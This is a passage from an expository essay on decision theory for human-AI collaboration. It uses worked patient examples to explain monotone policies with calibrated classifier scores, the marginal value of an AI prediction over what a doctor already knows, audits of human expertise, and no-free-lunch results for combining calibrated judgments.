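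*With both numbers and no restriction*, she can decide separately for each of the six groups. She treats the three groups that have eight ill patients each and doesn't treat the three that have two each. She is right about 8 patients in every group, 48 in total.

*With both numbers and a monotone policy*, she cannot make the best decision for every group. When her own confidence is high and the score is 0.5, only 2 of the 10 patients are ill, so she should leave them untreated. But she should treat patients with the same score when her confidence is middle, and patients with a score of 0.4 when her confidence is high. A monotone policy that treats either of those groups must also treat the first. She can treat all three groups and make 6 fewer right decisions in the first, or leave all three untreated and make 6 fewer in each of the other two. Treating all three is better and gives her 42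 right decisions.

| Own confidence, score | Ill | Score alone | Own confidence alone | Best monotone policy | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.4 | 2 | leave, 8 right | leave, 8 right | leave, 8 right | leave, 8 right |
| Middle, 0.4 | 2 | leave, 8 | leave, 8 | leave, 8 | leave, 8 |
| Middle, 0.5 | 8 | treat, 8 | leave, 2 | treat, 8 | treat, 8 |
| High, 0.4 | 8 | leave, 2 | treat, 8 | treat, 8 | treat, 8 |
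| High, 0.5 | 2 | treat, 2 | treat, 2 | treat, 2 | leave, 8 |
| High, 0.8 | 8 | treat, 8 | treat, 8 | treat, 8 | treat, 8 |
| Total right | | 36 | 36 | 42 | 48 |

(The table breaks the two ties in one particular way. The totals would be the same with the other choice.)

Even the restricted doctor gains from the score here, going from 36 to 42. In general, the best monotone policy does at least as well as the person or the classifier alone, whichever is better, because ignoring one of the two numbers is a monotone policy. The theorem shows that the user misses a further possible gain, but the score doesn't harm a user who finds the best monotone policy.

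She may well not find it. Suppose the doctor averages her own confidence with the score and treats when the average is above one half. For middle own confidence with a score of 0.5, and for high own confidence with a score of 0.4, the average is exactly 0.5, so she leaves both groups untreated. For high own confidence with a score of 0.5 it is 0.55, so she treats. She gets the decision wrong for most patients in all three groups and is right about only 30 of the sixty. A coin would do as well, and she would have had 36 by ignoring the classifier. The classifier and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated, and averaging them looks like a cautious thing to do. (Nalisnick and colleagues mention a broader no-free-lunch theorem about fixed rules for combining calibrated predictions.)

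### Why the failure doesn't go away with a better classifier

The main step of the proof compares two groups. Suppose the decision-maker's own confidence and the classifier's score are both at least as high in group 2 as in group 1, but the rate of illness is above the action threshold in group 1 and below it in group 2. The best policy treats only group 1. A monotone policy can't do that, even by choosing at random, because it must be at least as likely to treat group 2 as group 1. It therefore loses either the benefit of treating group 1 or the benefit of sparing group 2, or at least as much as the smaller of the two. In the table, each benefit is worth 6 right decisions, which is the gap between 48 and 42.

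With the right mixture of patients, the remaining groups make the average rate of illness rise with each step up in the score and in the person's own confidence, even though the rate falls between those two groups. The conflict remains when the rates change slightly, so there are infinitely many such settings.

The failure can occur even when the score is the true probability of illness given everything the classifier sees, so it isn't always due to a crude score that lumps together patients the classifier could have told apart. In the example of the sixty patients, suppose the classifier sees only one laboratory result, which can be A, B or C. Of the patients with result A, 40 percent are ill, compared with 50 percent for B and 80 percent for C. The classifier's scores are then the best that anyone could compute from its data. Neither more training data nor a better learning algorithm would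 change them or improve on the doctor's 42.

Recalibration does not help either. A monotone policy depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scores without changing their order does not affect how well the best monotone policy can do. A miscalibrated classifier that output 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 would have the same limit of 42, so in this sense calibration does not cause the problem.

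Changing the order wouldn't work in this example. Two groups share the score of 0.5. The doctor's own confidence is at the middle level in the group with eight ill patients and high in the group with two. Patients in both groups have laboratory result B, so the classifier must give them the same score. To separate the groups, it needs the doctor's own confidence as an input. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately within each level of that confidence, which supplies this input.

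### The fully informed Bayesian

One objection is that the doctor doesn't have to restrict herself to monotone policies. If she knows the table, she can read off the right decision for each group and get 48.

Decision theory is on the side of the objection. Take a doctor who knows the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of own confidence, score and outcome occurs, and who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each level of own confidence h,

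max over a of E[u(a, y) | h] ≤ Σ P(b | h) · max over a of E[u(a, y) | h, b], summed over all scores b.

The left side is the best she can do before seeing the score, and the right side is the best she can do, on average, after seeing it. The right side can't be smaller, because she could always take the same action whatever the score is. In the table, seeing the score leaves her at 8 right decisions when her own confidence is low, but takes her from 10 to 16 when it is middle and from 18 to 24 when it is high. With the score, she makes 12 more right decisions in total.

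This doctor doesn't need calibration, because she knows the joint distribution. She would do just as well if the classifier gave out the letters A, B and C, since she could get the meaning of each letter from the table. Someone with only the score does need calibration. Most real users are somewhere in between. They know something about the patient and have a rough sense of how good the classifier is, but they have never seen a table like this one.

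So the theorem depends entirely on restricting people to monotone policies, which Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez justify on the ground that such policies are rational. A confidence value is supposed to tell people how much to trust a prediction, so someone who uses it that way will trust a prediction more when the value is higher. A doctor who has only the score should treat when it is above some threshold, and the same is true of a doctor who has only their own confidence, if that confidence is sensible. It is natural to extend this rule to a doctor who has both. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez add that an optimal policy is easier to discover if it is monotone.

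People do seem to use both their own confidence and the score when they decide. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), participants guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile they had partly seen, first alone and then with a calibrated score for the probability that the card was red. On average, they were more likely to make red their final guess when they were more confident that the card was red and when the score was higher.

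A doctor who knows the table and still follows a monotone policy is not being rational. It is easier to defend calling her rational if she doesn't know the table. Suppose she knows both track records perfectly, so she has the last column and the bottom row of the first table but none of the six groups inside it. If the 2s and 8s are swapped in the four groups that combine middle or high own confidence with a score of 0.4 or 0.5, every total stays the same, but the right decision is reversed in all four. She can't tell from the track records which version is true. If she considers them equally likely, her probability of illness in each of the four groups is one half, and she has no reason to prefer a non-monotone policy to a monotone one. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) starts from this ambiguity.

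The Bayesian also loses her advantage if she believes the wrong table. A doctor who reasons flawlessly but believes the exchanged version when the original is true will make the wrong choice in four of the six groups. She will be right about 2 patients in each of those four and 8 in each of the other two, for a total of 24 out of 60. That is 12 fewer than she would get right without the classifier.

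Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, found a related failure in simulations. Their agent is a perfectly rational Bayesian who sees a model's prediction of the outcome, uses it to learn about the treatment, and then decides whether to treat. In their motivating example, a clinician's cancer patient has a predicted survival of two months. If the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is the better choice. The same prediction therefore supports opposite actions, depending on what the clinician believes about data she has never seen. In the simulations, one mistaken prior belief was enough to make outcomes worse with the prediction than without it, even when the model had the right form for the data. This problem differs from the one in Theorem 3 because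 it concerns the effect of the treatment, not monotone policies. But it does limit the objection that more information never hurts. A rational decision-maker will expect that to be true on average, but she can be wrong if she has mistaken beliefs about where the information comes from.

### Could she learn the table?

A doctor who sees enough patients and finds out what happened to them could estimate the rate in each of the six groups herself. If the rates are 20 and 80 percent, the more common outcome among five patients in a group will indicate the right decision 94 percent of the time, so about thirty patients in all would nearly be enough. If the rates were 45 and 55 percent, she would need about 245 patients in each group for the same reliability, or almost 1,500 in all, though each wrong decision would also matter less.

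The number of groups matters as well. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied the *regret* of a learner over T decisions, which is the total utility she loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Whatever method she uses, there are settings in which her expected regret is at least of the order of

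√(levels of own confidence × number of different scores × T).

In the worst case, a doctor has to learn separately about each combination of the classifier's score and her own confidence. If the score is a whole percentage and she has four levels of confidence, there are about 400 combinations. If the score can take infinitely many values, she can't learn the best policy at all without some further assumption.

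The paper studies human-alignment, the assumption that outcomes become no less likely as the score and the person's own confidence both rise. The best policy then sets one score threshold for each level of confidence. The doctor has to learn four thresholds instead of 400 separate decisions, and the bound on her regret no longer depends on the number of different scores. This gives some support to the claim about discoverability. Someone who can't feasibly learn a large table has good reason to stick to simple policies, and will do well where a simple policy is best.

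Both results assume that she learns the true outcome whatever she decides. That is realistic for some decisions. Doctors often start antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory culture, and they would get the result whether or not they had started. In many other cases, the outcome depends on the decision. A doctor who withholds a treatment doesn't find out whether it would have helped, so her table will have gaps for the groups she has learned not to treat.

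A program could keep the table for her, but it would need to record her own confidence for every patient, and in many schemes for combining human and machine judgments the human gives only a verdict. How much this loses can depend on a detail as small as how she reports a confidence of exactly one half. If she reports "ill" whenever her confidence is at least one half, the program can't separate her middle patients from her high ones. At scores of 0.4 and 0.5 she gives twenty "ill" verdicts each, and ten of those twenty patients are ill in both cases. The best the program can then do overall is 36, no better than either of them alone. If she reports "ill" only when her confidence is above one half, the middle patients join the low ones and the program can reach 48. Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general result for people whose verdict is a random draw from their own probabilities. Even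 the best possible combination of such a verdict with a model's full probabilities is not calibrated for the person's own grouping of cases, unless the model's output reveals that grouping.

### How common are such settings?

The theorem is about existence, so it can't tell a hospital whether its own patients look like the sixty in the table. It isn't hard to imagine how a reversal might arise, though. Suppose a doctor is looking for an acute lung illness, and the classifier sees only whether the patient has a chronic lung disease. Here are 200 invented patients:

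| | No chronic disease (score 0.16) | Chronic disease (score 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| Not breathless | 9 of 90 ill | 9 of 30 ill |
| Breathless | 7 of 10 ill | 28 of 70 ill |

The score is calibrated, and it is higher for patients with the chronic disease, who are more likely to have the acute illness. The doctor can also see who is breathless, and breathless patients have the acute illness more often than others (44 percent against 15). But the chronic disease can also cause breathlessness, so among breathless patients, those with higher scores have the acute illness less often (40 percent against 70). A doctor who is reassured by a score of 0.16 in a breathless patient has misread it, because that patient doesn't have the chronic disease to explain the breathlessness.

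If both errors are equally bad, the best policy is to treat only the ten breathless patients without chronic disease, which is right for 151 of the 200. The best monotone policy is to treat nobody, which is right for 147. The reversal is large and has a plausible cause, but the monotone policy gets only 4 more decisions wrong in 200, compared with 6 in 60 for the table from the proof. The difference is small because the reversal affects few patients and the two policies agree on most of the others.

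Even a large reversal does no harm if it doesn't cross the user's action threshold. The doctor in the earlier examples has a threshold of 0.2, and the rate of illness is at least that in every group of the sixty patients. She can therefore treat everyone, which is a monotone policy, and no policy does better. Only users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 are harmed by the reversal.

Evidence from real people suggests that the loss is often small. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tried to produce reversals. Participants saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile. For one group, the researchers skewed the selection so that, at any given score, a pile with fewer red cards was likely to show more of its red ones. The largest fall in the true chance of red as a participant's own confidence and the score rose was about 0.2 in this group and 0.06 in a group with no skew, compared with 0.6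 among the sixty patients. The best monotone policy was less accurate in the skewed group, but by a barely noticeable amount. The accuracy of participants' actual final guesses differed more between the groups, so the restriction to monotone policies can't explain most of the accuracy lost in the skewed group.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues looked at the four groups from the card game and at four other tasks, in which people judged the period of a painting, the presence of sarcasm, the city in a photograph, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In nearly all of these eight data sets, the chance of a positive outcome rose roughly with the score at most levels of people's own confidence. Learning methods that assumed a threshold policy found the best policy in all eight except the income task, with less regret than a method that didn't assume one.

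A hospital could not rely on the rate of one exception in eight, because half of the data sets come from the same card game, all eight involve quick judgments by experimental participants, and both kinds of error always counted equally. The researchers also sorted participants' own confidence into only four levels, and averaging within a level can hide a reversal. A specialist who has known a patient for years has far more side information than someone looking at 21 cards, and that information may be related to the patient's record in much more complicated ways.

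## How can one measure what a score adds to what a person already knows?

A hospital that buys a classifier for its doctors needs to know how much better they could decide with the score than without it. That depends on the doctors as well as the score, so the hospital can't measure it by testing the score alone.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the value of a signal, where a signal can be a score, a doctor's impression, or both together. Someone who knows nothing about the individual case does best to take the same action for everyone. The value of a signal S is the loss that she could avoid by using S optimally instead:

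v(S) = (lowest expected loss without S) − (lowest expected loss with S)

This is never negative, because she can always ignore S. If A is the score and H is what the person already knows, the *marginal value* of the score is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

For the sixty patients of the previous section, if both kinds of error are equally bad, a doctor who knows nothing gets 30 decisions right. She can get 36 right with either the score or her own confidence alone, and 48 with both. Measured in right decisions beyond those 30, v(A) and v(H) are 6 each, v(A, H) is 18, and the marginal value of the score is 12.

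Suppose another company offers the hospital a score that only restates the doctor's own confidence. This score, which we call the echo, is 0.2 when the doctor's confidence is low, 0.5 when it is middle and 0.6 when it is high.

| | Classifier's score | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Right decisions, used alone | 36 | 36 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.63 |
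| Best possible together with own confidence | 48 | 36 |
| Marginal value | 12 | 0 |

The four usual measures are the same for a useful score and a useless one, which differ only in the rows that include the doctor's own confidence.

Comparing scores by their value on their own can pick the one that helps the doctor less. Suppose a missed illness counts as a loss of 3 and a needless treatment as a loss of 1, so that the doctor's threshold for treating is 0.25. All of the classifier's scores are above that, so someone who had only the classifier would treat everyone, as she would without it, for a total loss of 30. Someone who had only the echo would leave the low group untreated and bring the loss down to 28. The echo looks better, but the doctor can already reach 28 by herself, so it would add nothing, whereas the classifier's score would bring her loss down to 24. Decision curves can mislead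 in the same way, since they compare a score with treating everyone or no one.

### Complements and substitutes

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal value to standalone value, v(A | H)/v(A), can be any number from zero upward. It is 2 for the classifier's score in the table and 0 for the echo. Their proof uses a logarithmic loss, but the construction is easier to follow if we count right decisions.

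Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a laboratory device reports "ill" or "healthy" with 90 percent accuracy. But a technician has wired the display backwards on 40 percent of the devices, and only the doctor can see which ones. The report alone is right 58 percent of the time, 8 points better than guessing. Knowing the wiring without the report is no better than guessing. A doctor who has both is right 90 percent of the time, so the report raises her accuracy by 40 points, five times as much as it does for someone who can't see the wiring. If 49 percent of the devices were backwards, her gain would be 50 times as large as that person's, and the ratio grows without limit as the share approaches one half. A calibrated score based on the report alone would put the probability of illness at 0.58 or 0.42, while the correct probability given what the doctor knows is 0.9 or 0.1.

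The ratio can be below 1. Suppose every device works properly and the doctor has already seen the reports for three quarters of her patients but knows nothing about the rest. Giving her all the reports helps only with the remaining quarter, so the ratio is 1/4.

Economists call two signals *complements* if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* if they are worth less. Amin and colleagues give a medical example of complements. One person in a thousand has a disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70 percent of the ill and 1 percent of the healthy, and their errors are independent. If only one of them has examined the patient, a flag means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. Two flags mean an 83.1 percent chance. A doctor who treats only when the chance of disease exceeds 20 percent would never act on a single opinion, so neither opinion has any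 value to her without the other. In a population of a million, using both would lead her to treat 490 of the thousand ill people and about 100 healthy ones.

The jump to 83 percent depends on the doctor and the AI making independent errors. If both had read the same X-ray and tended to misread the same shadows, the second flag would add much less information. Such an AI could be valuable to someone who can't read X-rays but nearly worthless to a radiologist. A vendor therefore can't give a single number for how much its product adds, as it can for AUROC.

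### Overlap

Amin and colleagues use a simple model to describe the cases between independence and repetition. The person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging cues that are equally reliable and have independent errors. The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

Suppose each of them averages 40 cues. The AI's estimate is then equally accurate whatever the overlap, but its worth to the person is not. In this case their formula says that the AI's estimate adds as much information as

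40 × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

fresh cues. With no overlap that is 40. With an overlap of one half it is about 13, although 20 of the AI's cues are new to her, and with an overlap of three quarters it is about 6, although 10 are new. She loses the rest because she sees only the AI's average and can't cleanly subtract the cues she has already counted. An AI that listed its evidence would be worth more to her than one that gave only a number.

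For a given overlap, the marginal value rises as the AI improves and falls as the person becomes more expert. Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work, not on the particular AI. If an improving AI draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool, the share that people already know stays roughly constant. This is plausible for a fixed source such as medical records, but it fails if developers add a new kind of sensor or improve their model mainly on evidence that doctors already read well. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real fields to future work.

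### Estimating marginal value from records

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate marginal value without counting cues. They need past cases with the score, the decision a person made without seeing it, and the true outcome. They also need a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. Their benchmark is the fully informed Bayesian from the previous section.

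An analyst can fit two statistical models to the records, one that predicts the outcome from the person's decision alone and one that uses both the decision and the score. For each case, the analyst finds the best action according to each model and the value that action would have had given the actual outcome. The average difference in value between the two models' actions measures what the score adds. The same calculation works for any other information.

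This method uses a person's recorded decisions as a proxy for everything she knows. Guo and colleagues reason that any information people use must eventually show up as variation in their decisions. That is fair, but a coarse record can hide much of that information. If the doctor of the sixty patients records only verdicts, the best result from verdict and score together is 36 or 48, depending on which verdict she records when her confidence is exactly one half. Her verdicts alone give 36 either way, so the score's estimated marginal value is 0 or 12 for the same doctor. The decisions must also be made before she sees the score, or they will already contain some of its information.

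The estimate also depends on the fitted models, including how well they are calibrated. Guo and colleagues prove that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, miscalibration in the model that uses all the information can make the estimate too low by at most twice that model's expected calibration error. In a check on chest X-rays, the estimated value of the same image data was 0.076, 0.086 or 0.108, depending on the kind of model used. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.026 to 0.039, so the estimates could be too low by up to 0.05 to 0.08, which is nearly as large as some of the estimates. A hospital therefore has little reason to rely on a small difference between two such estimates.

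The method also gives values for single cases, or more exactly for all cases with a particular score. For the sixty patients, this shows where the 12 extra right decisions come from. A score of 0.8 adds nothing, because the doctor is already confident about those ten patients and would treat them anyway. If she would otherwise leave the middle group untreated, all 12 come from the patients with a score of 0.5, which looks like the least informative score of all. (If she would treat the middle group, half of the gain moves to the patients at 0.4.)

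### Does a higher marginal value lead to better decisions?

Guo and colleagues tested this by having 421 people each guess the sale prices of twelve houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's prediction. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodeling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four undisguised facts. Their average errors were almost equal, at 14.3 and 14.5 percent of the price, but the estimated marginal value of the six-fact AI was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-fact AI.

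Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw how much each fact had moved it, calculated with a standard method called SHAP. A third group saw the same table with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. The average reductions in error, in percentage points, were:

| Participants saw | Six-fact AI | Four-fact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
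| Prediction and SHAP table | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction and highlighted table | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI with more complementary information helped people more. But the difference over all participants was only 0.28 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555), and without the highlights the order was reversed. The result for the highlights is much stronger. With the six-fact AI, people who saw them did better than people who saw either of the other displays, but with the four-fact AI they did worse than people who saw only the prediction. People who saw only a prediction seem to have moved some way toward it and gained about as much from one AI as from the other, since both were equally accurate. They seem to have needed help to find the extra information.

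The reductions in the table are larger than the marginal values because they are measured from people's first guesses, which a statistician could have improved without any AI. Marginal value is measured from the best possible use of those guesses.

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to existing data on heart problems confirmed by blood tests, comparing five image models with radiologists' reports on the same chest X-rays. Every model added at least 20 percent of the total available value beyond what the reports provided, and the reports added something to every model. But the researchers had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the models seemed to add may have been in the radiologists' own text. To avoid relying on a single payoff, they repeated the comparison for thresholds from 0 to 1, and the same model was best at every threshold.

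In a 5,524-participant study of fake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available value and people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. After people saw the AI's prediction, their final judgments contained only about 30 percent. Even an ideal reader of those final judgments would have done better with the AI's prediction.

### Testing what the person adds

Similarly, the value the doctor adds to the score is v(A, H) − v(A), which is again 12 for the sixty patients. A hospital considering automating a decision may want to know whether its doctors have information that no algorithm, not just this one, could extract from the recorded data.

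Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. Their null hypothesis is that among cases with the same recorded features, the expert's judgment is independent of the outcome. They pair cases with identical features and create many altered records, each by swapping the two expert judgments in randomly chosen pairs. If the null hypothesis is true, each altered record is as likely as the real one. If the real record contains fewer errors than almost all of the altered ones, the expert must have used something that the features leave out. Where no identical cases exist, they pair similar ones, which makes the test less reliable.

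They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which ranges from 0 to 23 and combines nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

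Judged by accuracy, the score seemed able to replace the physicians. They admitted 86 percent of patients, though only about 42 percent of all patients had a bad outcome. Their decisions were right 55 percent of the time, and they admitted 99 percent of the patients who had bad outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and would have included 98 percent of those patients.

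The test, however, suggested that physicians were using information beyond the nine facts. They can ask about blood-thinning drugs, for example, which are not among the nine. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the physicians' decisions changed the number of errors in only 44, the pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differed. In 42 of those 44, the physician had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other one home. If the null hypothesis were true, a result at least this lopsided in the physicians' favor would be as likely as getting at least 42 heads in 44 tosses of a fair coin. An expert can evidently have valuable information and still do worse overall than a simple rule, by using the rest of the evidence badly or, as here, by being very cautious.

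One weakness is that the decision to admit a patient may have influenced the outcome. Only an admitted patient could receive urgent treatment in the hospital. A similar patient whose bleeding stopped at home would count as having had no bad outcome. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on urgent treatment, and that readmissions reveal many of the patients whom physicians wrongly sent home. This only reduces the problem, and some of the 42 pairs may still reflect the admission itself.

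The test also detects information without measuring how useful it is. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same patients, sorted them into seven groups so that small decision trees could find almost no further differences in risk within a group. The physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant change.

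In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues link detecting whether an expert's judgment adds information to measuring how much it adds. Their result concerns a group of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart. If a simple linear regression predicts the outcome in that group from the expert's judgment, its mean squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, apart from a small allowance for approximation. Among the twenty patients with a score of 0.5, eight of the ten for whom the doctor's confidence is middle are ill, but only two of the ten for whom it is high. The covariance between high confidence and illness is −0.15, so the theorem gives an improvement of at least 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, and the error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The doctor's judgment is useful here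 even though the patients with high confidence are ill less often, because the regression can reverse the relationship.

They also looked at 500 chest X-rays that eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But on the 148 images where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists could still separate some healthy patients from ill ones. One radiologist correctly cleared 43 percent of the healthy patients and still recognized 84 percent of the ill. The radiologists had only the image, so they had seen something in it that the algorithms missed, rather than drawing on side information. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share would count as accuracy.

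### Possible and realized benefit

All of these methods measure what an ideal user could gain. Amin and colleagues show how this relates to the gain of an actual user. For squared error and a family of similar losses,

realized benefit = v(A | H) − average loss from the gap between her response and the ideal one.

The doctor who averages her own confidence with the score would have a mean squared error of 0.23 for the sixty patients if she used her confidence alone. The best use of both numbers would reduce the error to 0.16, so the score's marginal value is 0.07. Her averages differ from the correct probabilities by a mean squared gap of 0.064, so she gains only 0.006. If we count right decisions instead, averaging reduces her total from 36 to 30. Whether the score helped or harmed her depends on which utility we choose, and we can't settle that choice from records of scores and outcomes.

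Guo and colleagues compared possible with realized gains in the four tasks about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. These are mean squared errors:

| Task | Marginal value of the AI's score | Actual reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Income | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| City | 0.092 | 0.034 |

They say that marginal value predicts the improvement. It does for the top two tasks, but the order of the other two is reversed, and four tasks are too few to establish a pattern. In every task, people gained much less than they could have, only 12 to 37 percent of the marginal value. Even these shares may overstate what the score added, since part of each improvement may have come only from correcting flaws in people's first answers.

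Even a person who uses a score well may not be sure to gain from it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how closely the AI's signal follows the truth. She wants a rule that is sure to improve on her own judgment in every situation she considers possible. Such a rule exists if she can assume that the AI's signal is at least somewhat informative and that its errors are unrelated or opposite to hers. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is informative enough, and her own judgment noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

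Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The cautious combination had an error of 0.154, the same as the best use of the human forecasts alone. When humans and AI predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the cautious combination reduced the error by about 3 percent.

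They also tried prompts that were meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's. Only one, which told the AI to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative. The AI's forecasts became less accurate, with the mean squared error rising from 0.029 to 0.035, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the error by about 6 percent, twice as much as before.

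## Can two calibrated judgments be combined without knowing how they relate?

Suppose a doctor and a classifier are both calibrated, but nobody has kept records showing how their judgments relate. The doctor has two probabilities for each patient. She could average them, follow whichever is further from one half, or treat only if both are above one half. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that each of these rules can be less accurate than either the doctor or the classifier alone.

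They consider any fixed rule that turns the probabilities from two or more calibrated sources into a yes-or-no answer. They score a rule by how many answers it gets right, so both kinds of error count equally. They call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate source, whatever the cases are like. This is a very low standard, since people who build such systems usually hope for *complementarity*, meaning that the person and classifier together do better than either alone.

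The theorem is that *every reliable rule always follows the same source, except where another source is certain*. When the favored source gives exactly one half, the rule can go either way, but it must go the same way every time. Apart from the exception for certainty, any rule that sometimes achieves complementarity will do worse than all of its sources in some other setting. In the earlier theorem on monotone policies, the user picks the best such policy for her own patients, but here she has to fix the rule before she knows anything about how the two judgments relate.

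### Twenty-five patients

In this invented example, two clinics each have 25 patients. At both clinics, the doctor and the classifier each give every patient a score of either 0.8 or 0.4.

| Doctor | Classifier | Patients | Ill, first clinic | Ill, second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

At the first clinic, the doctor gives 15 patients a 0.8 probability of illness, and 12 of them are ill. She gives another 10 patients a probability of 0.4, and 4 of them are ill. The classifier's figures are the same, so both are calibrated. Alone, each is right about 18 of the 25 patients, the 12 ill ones at 0.8 and the 6 healthy ones at 0.4.

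When the two sources disagree, one gives 0.8 and the other gives 0.4. Following the more confident source leads to treatment, since 0.8 is further from one half than 0.4. Averaging also leads to treatment, since the average is 0.6. Treatment is right for only 4 of the 10 patients in dispute, so either method is right for 17 patients in total, fewer than either source alone. Someone who knew the joint distribution would leave those ten patients untreated and be right for 19.

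At the second clinic, most of the patients on whom the two sources disagree are ill, so she should not always hold back when they disagree. The same pairs of scores occur there as often as at the first clinic, both sources are again calibrated, and each is again right 18 times.

| Rule | Right, first clinic | Right, second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor, or always the classifier | 18 | 18 |
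| Average, or follow the more confident | 17 | 19 |
| Treat only if both are above one half | 19 | 17 |

She can't tell which clinic she is in from the two track records, or even from a count of how often the two sources disagree. She would have to find out what happened to the patients they disagreed about. Until then, the only way to be sure of getting 18 is to follow one source throughout.

### Why every such rule fails somewhere

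For any rule the doctor picks, the proof constructs a set of patients on which that rule fails. Suppose she treats only if both probabilities are above one half. She then doesn't treat a patient when she gives 0.8 and the classifier gives 0.4, even though her own judgment favors treatment. If four patients have those scores and all are ill, the rule is wrong about all four.

Both sources still have to be calibrated. The doctor's score of 0.8 requires one healthy patient for every four ill ones, so we add a healthy patient to whom she gives 0.8 and the classifier gives 0. The classifier's score of 0.4 requires six healthy patients for the four ill ones, so we add six to whom it gives 0.4 and the doctor gives 0. The doctor then judges 10 of the 11 patients correctly, and the classifier 7. The rule can judge at most 7 correctly, even if it gets every added patient right.

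The rule also goes against the classifier when the doctor gives 0.4 and the classifier gives 0.8. Swapping their roles gives another 11 patients, with the classifier right for 10 of them and the doctor right for 7. In the combined group of 22, both sources are still calibrated and each is right for 17 patients, but the rule is right for 14 at most.

Peng and colleagues do the same for any rule and any number of sources. If a rule doesn't always follow a particular source, it must disagree with that source at some combination of scores. They construct cases in which the rule is always wrong at that combination. To restore each source's calibration, they add cases with the opposite outcome, about which all the other sources are certain. A source that agreed with the rule at the chosen combination is wrong only there, so the rule can't be more accurate than that source. A source that disagreed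 is wrong only on the cases added for it, which never outnumber those at the chosen combination. They repeat this for each source and mix the results in equal parts, which makes the rule less accurate than every source.

The added patients in this construction have scores of exactly zero, but the example of the two clinics shows that familiar rules can fail even when no score is zero.

### The exception for certainty

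If a calibrated source gives a probability of 1, every case with that score is positive, whatever scores the other sources gave. It is therefore always safe to follow a calibrated source that is certain. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other only override obvious mistakes.

A high score doesn't guarantee that overriding the doctor will help. Of 100 patients to whom a calibrated classifier gives 0.95, five are healthy. If those are the five the doctor would have left untreated, every override is a mistake. A hospital also can't establish from a finite record that a score of 1 is always right. After 300 such scores without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. A hospital that adopts this division of labor is therefore taking a risk, though probably a small one.

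### What gets around the theorem

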